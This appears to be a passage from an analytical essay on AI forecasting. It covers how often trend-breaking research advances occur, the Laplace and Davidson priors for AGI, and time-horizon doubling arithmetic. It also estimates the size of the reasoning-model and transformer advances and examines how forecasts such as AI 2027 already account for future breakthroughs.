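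A jump of 100 years is much larger in a field that moves as fast as AI. When a time horizon doubles every four months, 100 years of progress is 300 doublings. Even the study's lower threshold of ten years would be 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. An advance that delivered two years of progress would multiply the time horizon by 64 and upset almost every published forecast, but it would be too small for the study to count. So although the study is good evidence that century-sized leaps are rare, it is only weak evidence about how often leaps of a year or two occur.

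AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, led many researchers to take up deep learning and would be on most lists of AI breakthroughs. AI Impacts found that it was not a ten-year jump in the error rate, though the comparison used only two years of earlier contest results. Its other AI case, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had no ten-year jump either. Outside AI, penicillin produced no such jump in American deaths from syphilis. Because a famous advance can leave a particular measure close to its earlier trend, counting famous advances will give a much higher rate than counting broken trends.

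The count also depends heavily on judgement. On some measure, 63 events produced a jump of at least ten years, but Grace judged the earlier trend too unclear in 48 cases, leaving 15 robust jumps, ten of them large. The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been following a steeper curve, which fits the earlier data better and was heading towards infinity in the late 1860s.

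How often large advances come also depends on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a large advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Grace uses transatlantic flight to explain how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range, and when one first managed the Atlantic in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the quickest liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, although nothing about aeroplanes had changed suddenly. She thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the later jump to ballistic missiles in the same way.

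AI agents may have crossed a similar threshold of usefulness in late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who counts that as a research breakthrough will overestimate how often new ideas arrive, and may miss the chance to predict the next threshold from existing trends.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, took a different approach by listing major technical insights in the history of AI and building an interactive model on the list. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the model's core assumption that AI progresses by accumulating insights that improve what a system can do without using more resources. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model estimates how long the rest will take.

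The forecast depends mostly on the guess about what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. In a simplified version, insights have arrived at a steady pace for 70 years and continue at that pace. If researchers have found half of what they need, the rest will take another 70 years. If they have found 80 per cent, it will take about 18 years, and if they have found 90 per cent, about eight. Forecasters can use the list of past insights to estimate how fast the total is growing, but not how large it has to become.

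The model also leaves out computing power, which has driven much of recent progress. It separates insights from computing power by design, on the assumption that more computing power alone will not be enough. A forecaster who accepts that assumption can still go wrong by ignoring computing power, because researchers need it to test ideas. An idea that fails on a weak AI model may also work on a stronger one, as happened with long chains of reasoning.

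Any list of insights also needs a rule for what belongs on it, and people can loosen that rule without noticing. The invented figures below cover four five-year periods. Within each period, every advance that people called a breakthrough was the same size.

| Period | Advances called breakthroughs | Size of each | Total knowledge gained | Advances of size 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
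| Years 6–10 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Years 11–15 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Years 16–20 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |

By the end, someone counting breakthroughs would see them four times as often, even though the knowledge gained in each period has halved. If only advances of size 5 or more counted, the count would drop to zero after year 10. The slowdown is easy to spot here because the advances shrink so fast. If each were only slightly smaller than the last, it would seem similar enough to also be called a breakthrough, and the slowdown could go unnoticed for a long time.

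Companies have a reason to keep calling their advances breakthroughs, but forecasters can make the opposite mistake. As people get used to what AI can do, a method that would have astonished them in 2020 may seem routine in 2026. If forecasters' threshold for a breakthrough rises with their expectations, they will conclude that breakthroughs have stopped even when advances are as large as ever. The safest rule is to choose a measure and a minimum size before looking at the news. For example, a forecaster could count only advances that put the measure at least a year ahead of its previous trend.

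Large advances are also hard to date. Greenblatt suspects that their effects are usually spread over time, because researchers need to collect data, scale up training and learn how best to use a new method. Kokotajlo similarly argues that in 2020 someone could have predicted that companies would soon tune language models into a mass-market chatbot. By mid-2022 some smart people he knew were wondering whether the models had hit a wall, and the chatbot arrived a few months later. A count made in mid-2022 would have missed this advance even though its main ingredients already existed, so any list of advances is probably incomplete for the most recent years.

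### A rate for something that has never happened

Nobody can calculate the historical frequency of AGI, or of continual learning as good as a person's, because neither exists yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has not happened in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to assuming that the observer saw one success and one failure before the trials began.

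Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the rule to AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. AI research is usually said to have begun with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the chance for the following year was 1/66, or 1.5 per cent. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years was

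65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

This rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's model by the research institute Epoch AI, adds that their chance of success within ten years would have been 91 per cent.

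Davidson keeps the method but replaces the starting assumption. In the version he prefers, a first-year chance of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n failed years. Laplace's rule is the case where X equals 2. Davidson judged that X should lie between 100 and 1,000, based on other ambitious technologies that serious fields were trying to build, inventions that had transformed work and society, and the time mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. With X at 300, the chance of AGI was 1/364 for 2021 alone and about 4 per cent by 2036. After combining several versions of the model, he settled on a central estimate of 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

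The same formula can give a starting estimate for a particular missing advance. Suppose a forecaster thinks researchers have seriously pursued it for six years, and would have given them a 1 in 20 chance of success in the first year. Her estimate for next year is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent, and for the next three years about 11 per cent. The yearly chance has fallen only slightly from 5 per cent because someone who expects a problem to take twenty years learns little from six years without a solution. Davidson similarly concludes that, in his framework, anyone who gave AGI by 2036 a chance below about 5 per cent must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

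Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of the outside-view models it reviewed, which rely on comparisons with other cases and not on the details of how AI works. The drawback is that the model misses changes in what AI can do. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has received only annual figures for researchers and computing power, along with the news that AGI has not arrived. This person would not know that language models exist. In the simplest version of the model, with X at 300, the yearly chance of AGI fell from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/369 at the end of 2025, even though AI went from writing passable paragraphs to completing programming projects in that period.

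In 2022 Epoch AI listed this omission among the model's weaknesses and thought it made the near-term probabilities too high, since the AI of the day was nowhere near AGI. It probably makes them too low now. Davidson intended his figure only as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and for AGI that evidence is now far more informative than the starting point. For an advance that researchers have barely begun to work on, forecasters may still have to rely mostly on the starting point.

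### What a short record can show

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, modern AI's history would still be too short to establish the rate precisely. Suppose a forecaster finds exactly one trend-breaking advance in the past ten years. If such advances came every two years on average, she would see one or none in a decade only 4 per cent of the time, so she can fairly safely reject that rate. But if they came every four years, she would see one or none about 29 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out that rate. The chance of another advance within three years would then be 53 per cent, about twice the chance if they came every ten years.

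A forecaster who is unsure how often large advances come can assign probabilities to several possible rates, as Scott Alexander did with laboratory leaks. If she gives equal weight to yearly chances of 5, 10 and 25 per cent, her estimate for this year is about 13 per cent. An advance this year would raise her estimate for next year to just under 19 per cent, and a year without one would lower it to 12.5 per cent. She would need to see several advances in quick succession to be convinced that they now come every few years, and she would still have to check that she hadn't started counting smaller advances as large.

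### Whether the rate is changing

All these estimates are based on the past, but the field now has many more researchers and far more computing power than it had ten years ago, and it has AI to help with the work.

Davidson tested how much the field's growth could matter by changing what counts as a trial. When each calendar year is one trial, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent. It rises to 8 per cent when each trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and to 15 per cent when trials are based on the computing power used to develop the largest systems. These estimates are higher because he expected researcher-years and computing power to grow quickly, which means more trials per year.

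If each 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years counts as one trial, the field has to keep growing to maintain its rate of discovery. A field that has accumulated a million researcher-years and adds 100,000 a year gets about ten trials in the next year. Ten years later, with the same number of people at work, the total has doubled and the field gets only about five. This fits the common experience that people find the easiest ideas first.

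In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests that trend-breaking breakthroughs should become less frequent as the field grows, because of the law of large numbers. One good idea can transform a year's progress when only a handful of people work on a problem, but with thousands of people, successes and failures average out and overall progress is smoother. Advances could therefore become more common while trend-breaking ones become rarer.

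He adds that this argument is less secure if research is heavy-tailed, with a few projects contributing far more than all the others. The heavier the tail, the weaker the averaging. Suppose the chance that a project's contribution exceeds some large size x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, where a is greater than 1. As the number of projects n grows, the largest one's share of the total shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/a − 1). If a is 2, making the field a hundred times larger cuts that share tenfold. If a is 1.1, the same growth cuts it by only about a third, so one project can still disrupt the trend in a very large field.

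Nobody has a good estimate of how often large advances come in AI research. AI Impacts studied technological trends where it expected to find large jumps, and in the average trend, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. This suggests that most technologies advance mainly in smaller steps, though a few get a large part of their progress from a single event. Progress in AI may also be less steady than the number of researchers implies, because laboratories copy one another. After OpenAI released o1, other companies adopted the same approach, and thousands of researchers were soon working on variations of one idea. If a better idea replaces it, they may all change course together.

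AI's help with research is harder to judge, partly because the most quotable figures, such as the share of code AI writes, don't measure how much faster research goes. In late 2025, when Greenblatt was writing, AI probably produced most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but the staff reported that it made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster. He guessed that AI was speeding up AI research as a whole by 10 per cent at most. He also estimated that even if AI made engineers effectively ten times as fast, overall progress might be only about 70 per cent faster. Engineers who write code faster still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running.

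That December, the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from expecting research to speed up less before coding was fully automated.

The evidence from 2026 points to more help than that, but the November figures range from a small increase in the pace of progress at OpenAI to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

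A forecaster who expects one trend-breaking advance every ten years, on average, would put the chance of one within three years at 26 per cent. If AI makes such advances 10 per cent more frequent, the chance rises to 28 per cent. It rises to 40 per cent if they become 70 per cent more frequent, and to 45 per cent if they become twice as frequent. Even doubling the frequency makes less difference than the uncertainty in a ten-year record, which cannot rule out a 53 per cent chance without AI's help.

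She also has reason to doubt that trend-breaking advances would speed up as much as everything else. AI has so far helped most with engineering, which lets researchers test more of the ideas they already have. This brings large advances sooner only if researchers had more good ideas than they could test. And if AI speeds up all research equally, the trend becomes steeper, so an advance has to be larger to stand out from it. A forecaster who has already shortened her doubling time to allow for AI's help would count part of that help twice if she also doubled the rate of breakthroughs she expects.

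## What one advance does to a measured trend

A large research advance can raise a measured trend once and leave it rising at its old rate, or it can make the trend steeper from then on. Forecasters need to distinguish these effects because they bring a target date forward by very different amounts.

### A jump and a steeper slope

If the best models' time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

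months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A 2-hour horizon is about 6.4 doublings short of a 167-hour working month (log₂ of 167/2), so with a doubling time of seven months the wait is about 45 months. An advance that immediately doubles the horizon removes one doubling and saves seven months. If an advance instead halves the doubling time, all 6.4 doublings remain, but each takes three and a half months, which saves about 22 months. The table adds a second case, in which horizons have reached 16 hours and double every four months.

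| Starting point | Wait without the advance | Saved if the horizon doubles once | Saved if the doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, doubling every 7 months | 45 months | 7 months | 22 months |
| 16 hours, doubling every 4 months | 13.5 months | 4 months | 7 months |

One advance saves less calendar time when progress is already fast. If the horizon doubles every four months, an advance that doubles it at once saves only four months. An advance that speeds up the trend saves less time as the horizon nears the target, because fewer doublings remain. To save as much time as halving the doubling time, a one-time jump would have to multiply a 2-hour horizon by about nine, but a 16-hour horizon by only a little over three.

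The working month is an illustration, not a threshold for general AI. On the page where it tracks its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in a field necessary for general AI is a hundredth as long as in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, which adds more than two years to the wait at four months per doubling. With more doublings to go, a change of slope also matters more than it does in the table.

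A forecaster usually can't tell a jump from a steeper slope when the first result comes in. Suppose horizons are at 2 hours and double every seven months. She expects 4 hours after seven months, but a new model reaches 8. If this was a jump and the doubling time is still seven months, the wait for a 167-hour horizon is now about 31 months. If the doubling time has fallen to three and a half months, the wait is about 15. Seven months later, the best models should reach 16 hours if it was a jump and 32 if the slope is steeper. Until then, she has to give some weight to both.

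Measurement errors can hide a difference of that size. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and measured old models again. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although no model had changed, this revision shortens the forecast time for horizons to grow from 16 hours to 167 by nearly four months, about as much as a sudden doubling of the horizon would.

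### The size of the reasoning advance

Reasoning models are the best recent example, because researchers have measured both the initial jump and what followed. Epoch AI estimated the jump by calculating how much more computing power GPT-4o would have needed in its initial training to match o1, which was probably built from it. It fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times the compute. Anthropic's models gave a similar central estimate, but with a range from 1 to 100 times.

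Part of that gain came from letting the models think for longer. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, and the longer thinking made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or working out where a photograph was taken.

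We can convert a tenfold gain into time by comparing it with ordinary progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The compute used for training also doubled about every six months. Together these doubled "effective compute" about every three and a half months, so a tenfold gain was equivalent to a little under a year of progress.

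Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, gives a similar result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, non-reasoning models gained about six points a year. The best score was 130 in June 2024, and in September OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 136.6. At the old rate, the best score would have risen about 1.4 points in those 12 weeks, so o1-mini was roughly five points, or ten months, ahead of the trend. Because its score is uncertain, the lead could have been anywhere from three to 13 months.

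The initial jump equaled somewhat less than a year of progress at the old rate of six points a year. The best score then rose by about 14 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, about 21 points above where the old rate would have taken it from 130. That gap equals more than three years of progress at the old rate, and only about five of the 21 points came from the initial jump. Most of the effect therefore came from the faster rate of improvement, which nobody could have measured in September 2024.

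The old rate is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without reasoning models. Epoch AI's series of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after companies had turned their attention to reasoning. Those companies might have found other ways to speed up progress if reasoning had failed.

### Testing for acceleration

A few points can land above a trend line by chance and look like acceleration, and a more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of whether progress sped up. It compared curves by how well they predicted results that were not used to fit them.

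They fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics tests, and another they built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and rate |
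| Line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, on a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | The rate grows without limit as a particular date approaches |

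The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and recorded how far its predictions missed the later results. They then added one observation and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of models, they prepared the data in four ways. One version, for example, used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

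For the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line performed best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could have gone undetected.

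The result is strong evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Several other accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well as the two lines did, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, and the curves lead to very different forecasts. If the two lines are right, the time horizon keeps doubling every few months. On the exponential curve the doubling time keeps shrinking, and on the hyperbola it reaches zero by a fixed date. The researchers also say that their method for deciding which curves were close to the best is approximate, not a formal statistical test.

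The study also cannot isolate one idea as the cause, because within a few months companies began training more heavily with reinforcement learning, spending more compute on each answer and having models write out their reasoning. An Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in the Capabilities Index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, but dated the change in METR's time horizon to October, just after them. A date estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months, but something other than reasoning may have contributed.

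The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A forecaster predicting when programming will be automated can use the steeper slope with little adjustment, but forecasts of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work should allow for slower progress on tasks that are harder to check.

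### Whether the steeper slope lasts

In 2025 some forecasters expected the faster progress to be temporary. Reasoning training at first used a tiny share of the compute that companies put into a model, so they could scale it up many times over without building new data centres. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as total compute. These forecasters therefore expected the rapid growth to end soon, leaving the long-run trend in time horizons less than a year ahead of its old path.

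Figures published by Epoch AI that year made the first part of the argument plausible. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as it had on o1, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's R1, a model roughly as good as o1, used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for this stage, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ in total. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every four months and total compute grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months. Epoch AI similarly thought that the fast scaling might end within a year, and that progress in reasoning models could then slow. But it also noted that most of the progress might have come from better data or algorithms rather than compute, in which case progress could continue.

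A temporary change of slope has the same lasting effect as a jump. If the doubling time falls from D to d for T months and then returns to D, the trend ends up ahead by

T × (D ÷ d − 1) months

If the doubling time is four months instead of seven, after one year the trend is nine months ahead of where it would have been, which is close to the prediction in the 2025 argument. After two years, it is 18 months ahead.

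The faster growth, with a doubling time of four months, had lasted nearly two years when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, at the top of the range METR could measure. By then the trend was roughly 17 months ahead of its old path. Epoch AI's index, which has no such ceiling yet, gained 13.4 points in the 11 months between o1-mini and GPT-5, and another 12.5 in the ten months between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Progress had not slowed, although under the 2025 argument it should have by then.

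"Less than a year" was therefore too low, but the steeper slope may still be temporary. Companies may have had more room to scale reasoning training than outsiders thought. Or that room may have run out when outsiders expected, and larger data centres, undisclosed methods or AI's own help with research may have kept the slope steep. Public test scores can't distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for 2027. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal work is weak evidence for a slowdown.

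A forecaster who can't decide whether the faster trend will last can also calculate the cases in between. If the doubling time stays at four months for six more months and then returns to seven, going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 19 months, compared with 13.5 if it stays at four and nearly 24 if it returns to seven immediately. For a target this close, whether the faster trend lasts affects the forecast more than most single advances do.

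### Why large advances arrive gradually

OpenAI reportedly began working on reasoning models in 2023 and had a prototype late that year. It first released the method to the public in September 2024, with o1-preview and o1-mini. The full o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. Over these releases, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130 to 136.6, then to 142.7 and, after Google briefly took the lead, to 147.1.

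If OpenAI had kept the method secret until o3 was ready, and no other company had found it, the best score would have gone from GPT-4.5's 137.6 to 147.1 in one day. That is about 19 months of progress at the old rate, and people would probably remember it as one of the largest leaps in the history of AI. In fact, no single release in that period raised the best score by more than seven points.

The advance also arrives gradually for reasons other than the time researchers need to collect data and scale up training. The first version of a method is usually poor, and researchers try it on small models before a company will risk an expensive training run. Companies also release intermediate versions to earn money from them, and rivals start to catch up. DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. But companies do their largest training runs only occasionally, so several improvements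 can arrive together in one model, which makes progress less smooth.

Forecasts may need to change suddenly even when scores rise gradually. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies were early on the curve for this kind of training and could make big gains quickly. A forecaster who believed him could have expected a model much like o3 and shortened her timeline at once, so o3's arrival in April should have changed it very little. A forecaster who extrapolated from past scores would have shortened her timeline a little with each new model and reached the same view several months later.

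### The transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all language models now use this neural-network design. Ho and colleagues estimated its effect from 231 language models of different designs, published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the transformer improved models about as much as multiplying their compute by 7.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They calculated that this was about a fifth of the gains from better methods over nine years, equivalent to nearly two years of such progress.

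They also tested whether methods had begun to improve faster at some point, by comparing doubling times before and after each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only with the 2017 cut-off. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one. In their analysis, one of the best-known advances in AI therefore looks mostly like a one-time jump rather than a lasting speed-up.

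Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a much larger effect by running experiments. They removed later improvements, such as better optimisers and activation functions, from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped.

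By contrast, the disadvantage of the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer. A later correction to how developers divide a budget between larger models and more data, which also matters more at larger scale, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain that the researchers could reconstruct, and the transformer alone accounted for 72 per cent. They conclude that progress consists of long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of design.

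The two studies therefore put the transformer's share at about 20 per cent and 72 per cent. Ho and colleagues worked from published models of varying quality and warn that their method can't reliably measure single innovations. Gundlach and colleagues made controlled comparisons, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and they had to extrapolate a very long way. A small error in the LSTM's curve would greatly change the 352 figure, and they concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. The true share could be well inside that range, but even 20 per cent is a large share for one idea.

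If the advantage does grow with compute, a single idea can produce both a jump and a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year because companies keep training larger models, even without new discoveries. The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency relative to an earlier transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 per cent as a steady flow of new ideas would be counting one idea from 2017 repeatedly.

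That kind of slope also depends on how fast spending grows. The 63 per cent figure is based on training budgets growing about fourfold a year. If the advantage follows a power law and budgets only double each year, the advantage grows by about 27 per cent a year. Forecasters who expect shortages of money, electricity or chips to slow the growth of compute should expect the benefits of earlier breakthroughs to grow more slowly too.

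A new advance is hard to judge from its first results. A design that gains more from added compute may look only slightly better on a small model, or even worse, and researchers may not recognise its value until someone pays for a large training run. A twofold gain at one model size could be a single jump worth a few months or the beginning of a much steeper trend. Results at two sizes are far more informative, because a gain that rises from twofold to fourfold as compute grows a hundredfold may keep rising, while one that stays at twofold will probably save only the few months it has already saved.

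## Advances that forecasts already count on

How far an advance should move a forecast depends on its size and on whether the forecaster had already assumed that something like it would come. In the LessWrong exchange of July 2025, the reply's writer made this point about people who expected AGI in 2027 or 2028. To apply it to a particular forecast, we have to find how the forecaster accounted for future advances. Some forecasters name and date the advances they expect, usually in a scenario. Others extend a trend that earlier advances produced, which assumes that more will follow at a similar rate. A few list what AI still lacks and estimate how long each gap will take to close.

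### Named advances

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and dates three changes of method to early 2027. In January, OpenBrain starts training its model Agent-2 almost continuously, replacing it each day with a version trained on data that the previous version produced the day before. *AI 2027* describes this as effectively "online learning". In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain's researchers make two breakthroughs: neuralese with memory, and iterated distillation and amplification. The company builds both into its next model, Agent-3.

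Neuralese removes a bottleneck in how language models reason. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and within each step information passes only from its early layers to its late ones. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through text, because the late layers can send a result back to the early ones only as a token. If the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the model. With neuralese, the model feeds back a list of several thousand numbers, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Its long-term memory would also consist of such lists instead of written notes.

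Neuralese was not a new idea in 2025. Researchers at Meta had published a version the year before, and the authors were forecasting when it would become worth using. When an ordinary model trains on existing text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the words before each one are already available. A neuralese model has to work through the sentence word by word, because it must compute the numbers it feeds back at each step before it can take the next. The authors guessed that this slower training had kept leading companies from adopting the method. They expected the tradeoff to be much more favourable by April 2027, because techniques would improve and more of the training would happen in its later stages.

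Iterated distillation and amplification repeats two steps. In amplification, developers use far more computing power than usual to get better answers out of a model, for example by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. In distillation, they train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computing power, and then they amplify the new model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30 per cent of attempts. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 97 per cent of the time, and if something can reliably pick out the correct answers, developers can use them as training data.

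The method depends on a reliable way to judge results. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed human players at Go, learned this way because the rules of the game determine who has won. Early versions of the method had also worked for years in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In the scenario, the advance comes in 2027, when models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a report, for developers to use the method on many other tasks.

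AI 2027 assumes that Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress and that Agent-3, though a superhuman coder, raises it only to about four times the human pace. Someone who adopted this forecast would therefore have counted on both the breakthroughs and a great deal of automated help in finding them. If human researchers made neuralese worthwhile without that help, it would be a bigger surprise than its date alone suggested.

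An earlier case is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He expected models to think about a problem for much longer, use a computer as a person does, and learn the background to a job as a new employee would. He thought these changes together could turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague by about 2027. Longer thinking arrived within months, with o1. Computer use took longer to become reliable, but by the end of 2025 programmers were handing whole projects to agents. Learning a job is the least complete, since forecasters in 2026 still listed continual learning among the abilities that models lacked. Anyone who had already accepted Aschenbrenner's forecast had little reason to shorten it when o1 appeared.

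### Advances inside a trend

Most forecasters who extend a trend don't name specific advances, but the trend already includes the effects of past ones. In the notes to its scenario, AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. It counts even paradigm shifts, such as the move from game-playing systems to language models, as algorithmic progress.

The group's forecasting model handles research in the same way. Lifland explains its workings in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A company's research effort depends on how many experiments it can run and on its "research taste", or skill in choosing and interpreting them. Effort accumulates over time into a research stock. Software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, then grows with the stock:

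efficiency = constant × (research stock)^(1/β)

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Raising efficiency tenfold takes β tenfold increases in the stock, so a higher β means slower progress. The group sets β by running the model over the field's history since about 2012 and choosing the value that matches what happened.

That history includes the transformer and the first reasoning models, so β already reflects them. To illustrate with invented totals, suppose the research stock has grown a hundredfold since 2012 and efficiency ten-thousandfold. Each tenfold increase in the stock has then raised efficiency a hundredfold, and the model predicts that the next one will too. If the transformer supplied a fifth of the past gain on a logarithmic scale, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the next tenfold increase would raise efficiency only about 40-fold without another idea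 of that kind. The forecast therefore assumes that such ideas will contribute a factor of 2.5. If the transformer's share was 72 per cent, as Gundlach and colleagues found, everything else would raise efficiency less than fourfold, and the forecast assumes a factor of nearly 28 from such ideas.

The model doesn't seem to have a separate term for a change of method. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the December 2025 version, Kokotajlo asks whether the group should "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope" but leaves the question open. Without such a term, the model spreads the benefit of rare ideas evenly over the years, which could give the right average but too narrow a range. If ideas as large as the transformer come once a decade on average, about three-quarters of three-year periods will contain none, but the model predicts a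 little of the benefit in every period.

Which advances a trend already includes also depends on the years the forecaster uses to draw it. When Kokotajlo replaced the model's accelerating time-horizon curve with a steady exponential, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2034. When he used the doubling time of about four months seen since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, the date was 2030. He kept his other settings fixed, though he doubted that he should. The four-year difference comes from assuming that the faster progress of the reasoning period will continue.

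The formula, which economists call the Jones model, is open to doubt. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers applying it to AI have so far relied on flawed data. If β is wrong, the forecast includes the wrong amount of future invention.

Greenblatt doubted that a breakthrough would bring powerful AI by early 2027, partly because "some substantial advances are already priced in for the existing trend", as he wrote in his Redwood Research post. A forecaster who moves the extrapolated date earlier to account for another advance may be counting it twice. He allowed that a trend may include difficulties as well. Longer tasks involve harder and more varied steps, so the slow work of fixing a model's last weaknesses may already be holding the time-horizon trend down. A forecaster who adds years to the extrapolated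 date for "last-mile problems" could therefore be counting those problems twice.

### Gaps with a time to close

The forecasts published alongside AI 2027 also used a list of gaps. To estimate the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to close that gap without AI's help, then divided by the speed-up AI would provide. Lifland gives an example from memory of three years of human work and a fivefold speed-up, which makes the gap about seven months.

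With this method, an advance can arrive years early and still shorten the forecast very little. Suppose a laboratory announces an advance today that would have taken human researchers one of those three years. The forecaster already expected AI to do that work at five times human speed, in about ten weeks, so the advance shortens her forecast by only about ten weeks. It would shorten the forecast more only if it also helped with earlier stages, such as reaching the superhuman coder.

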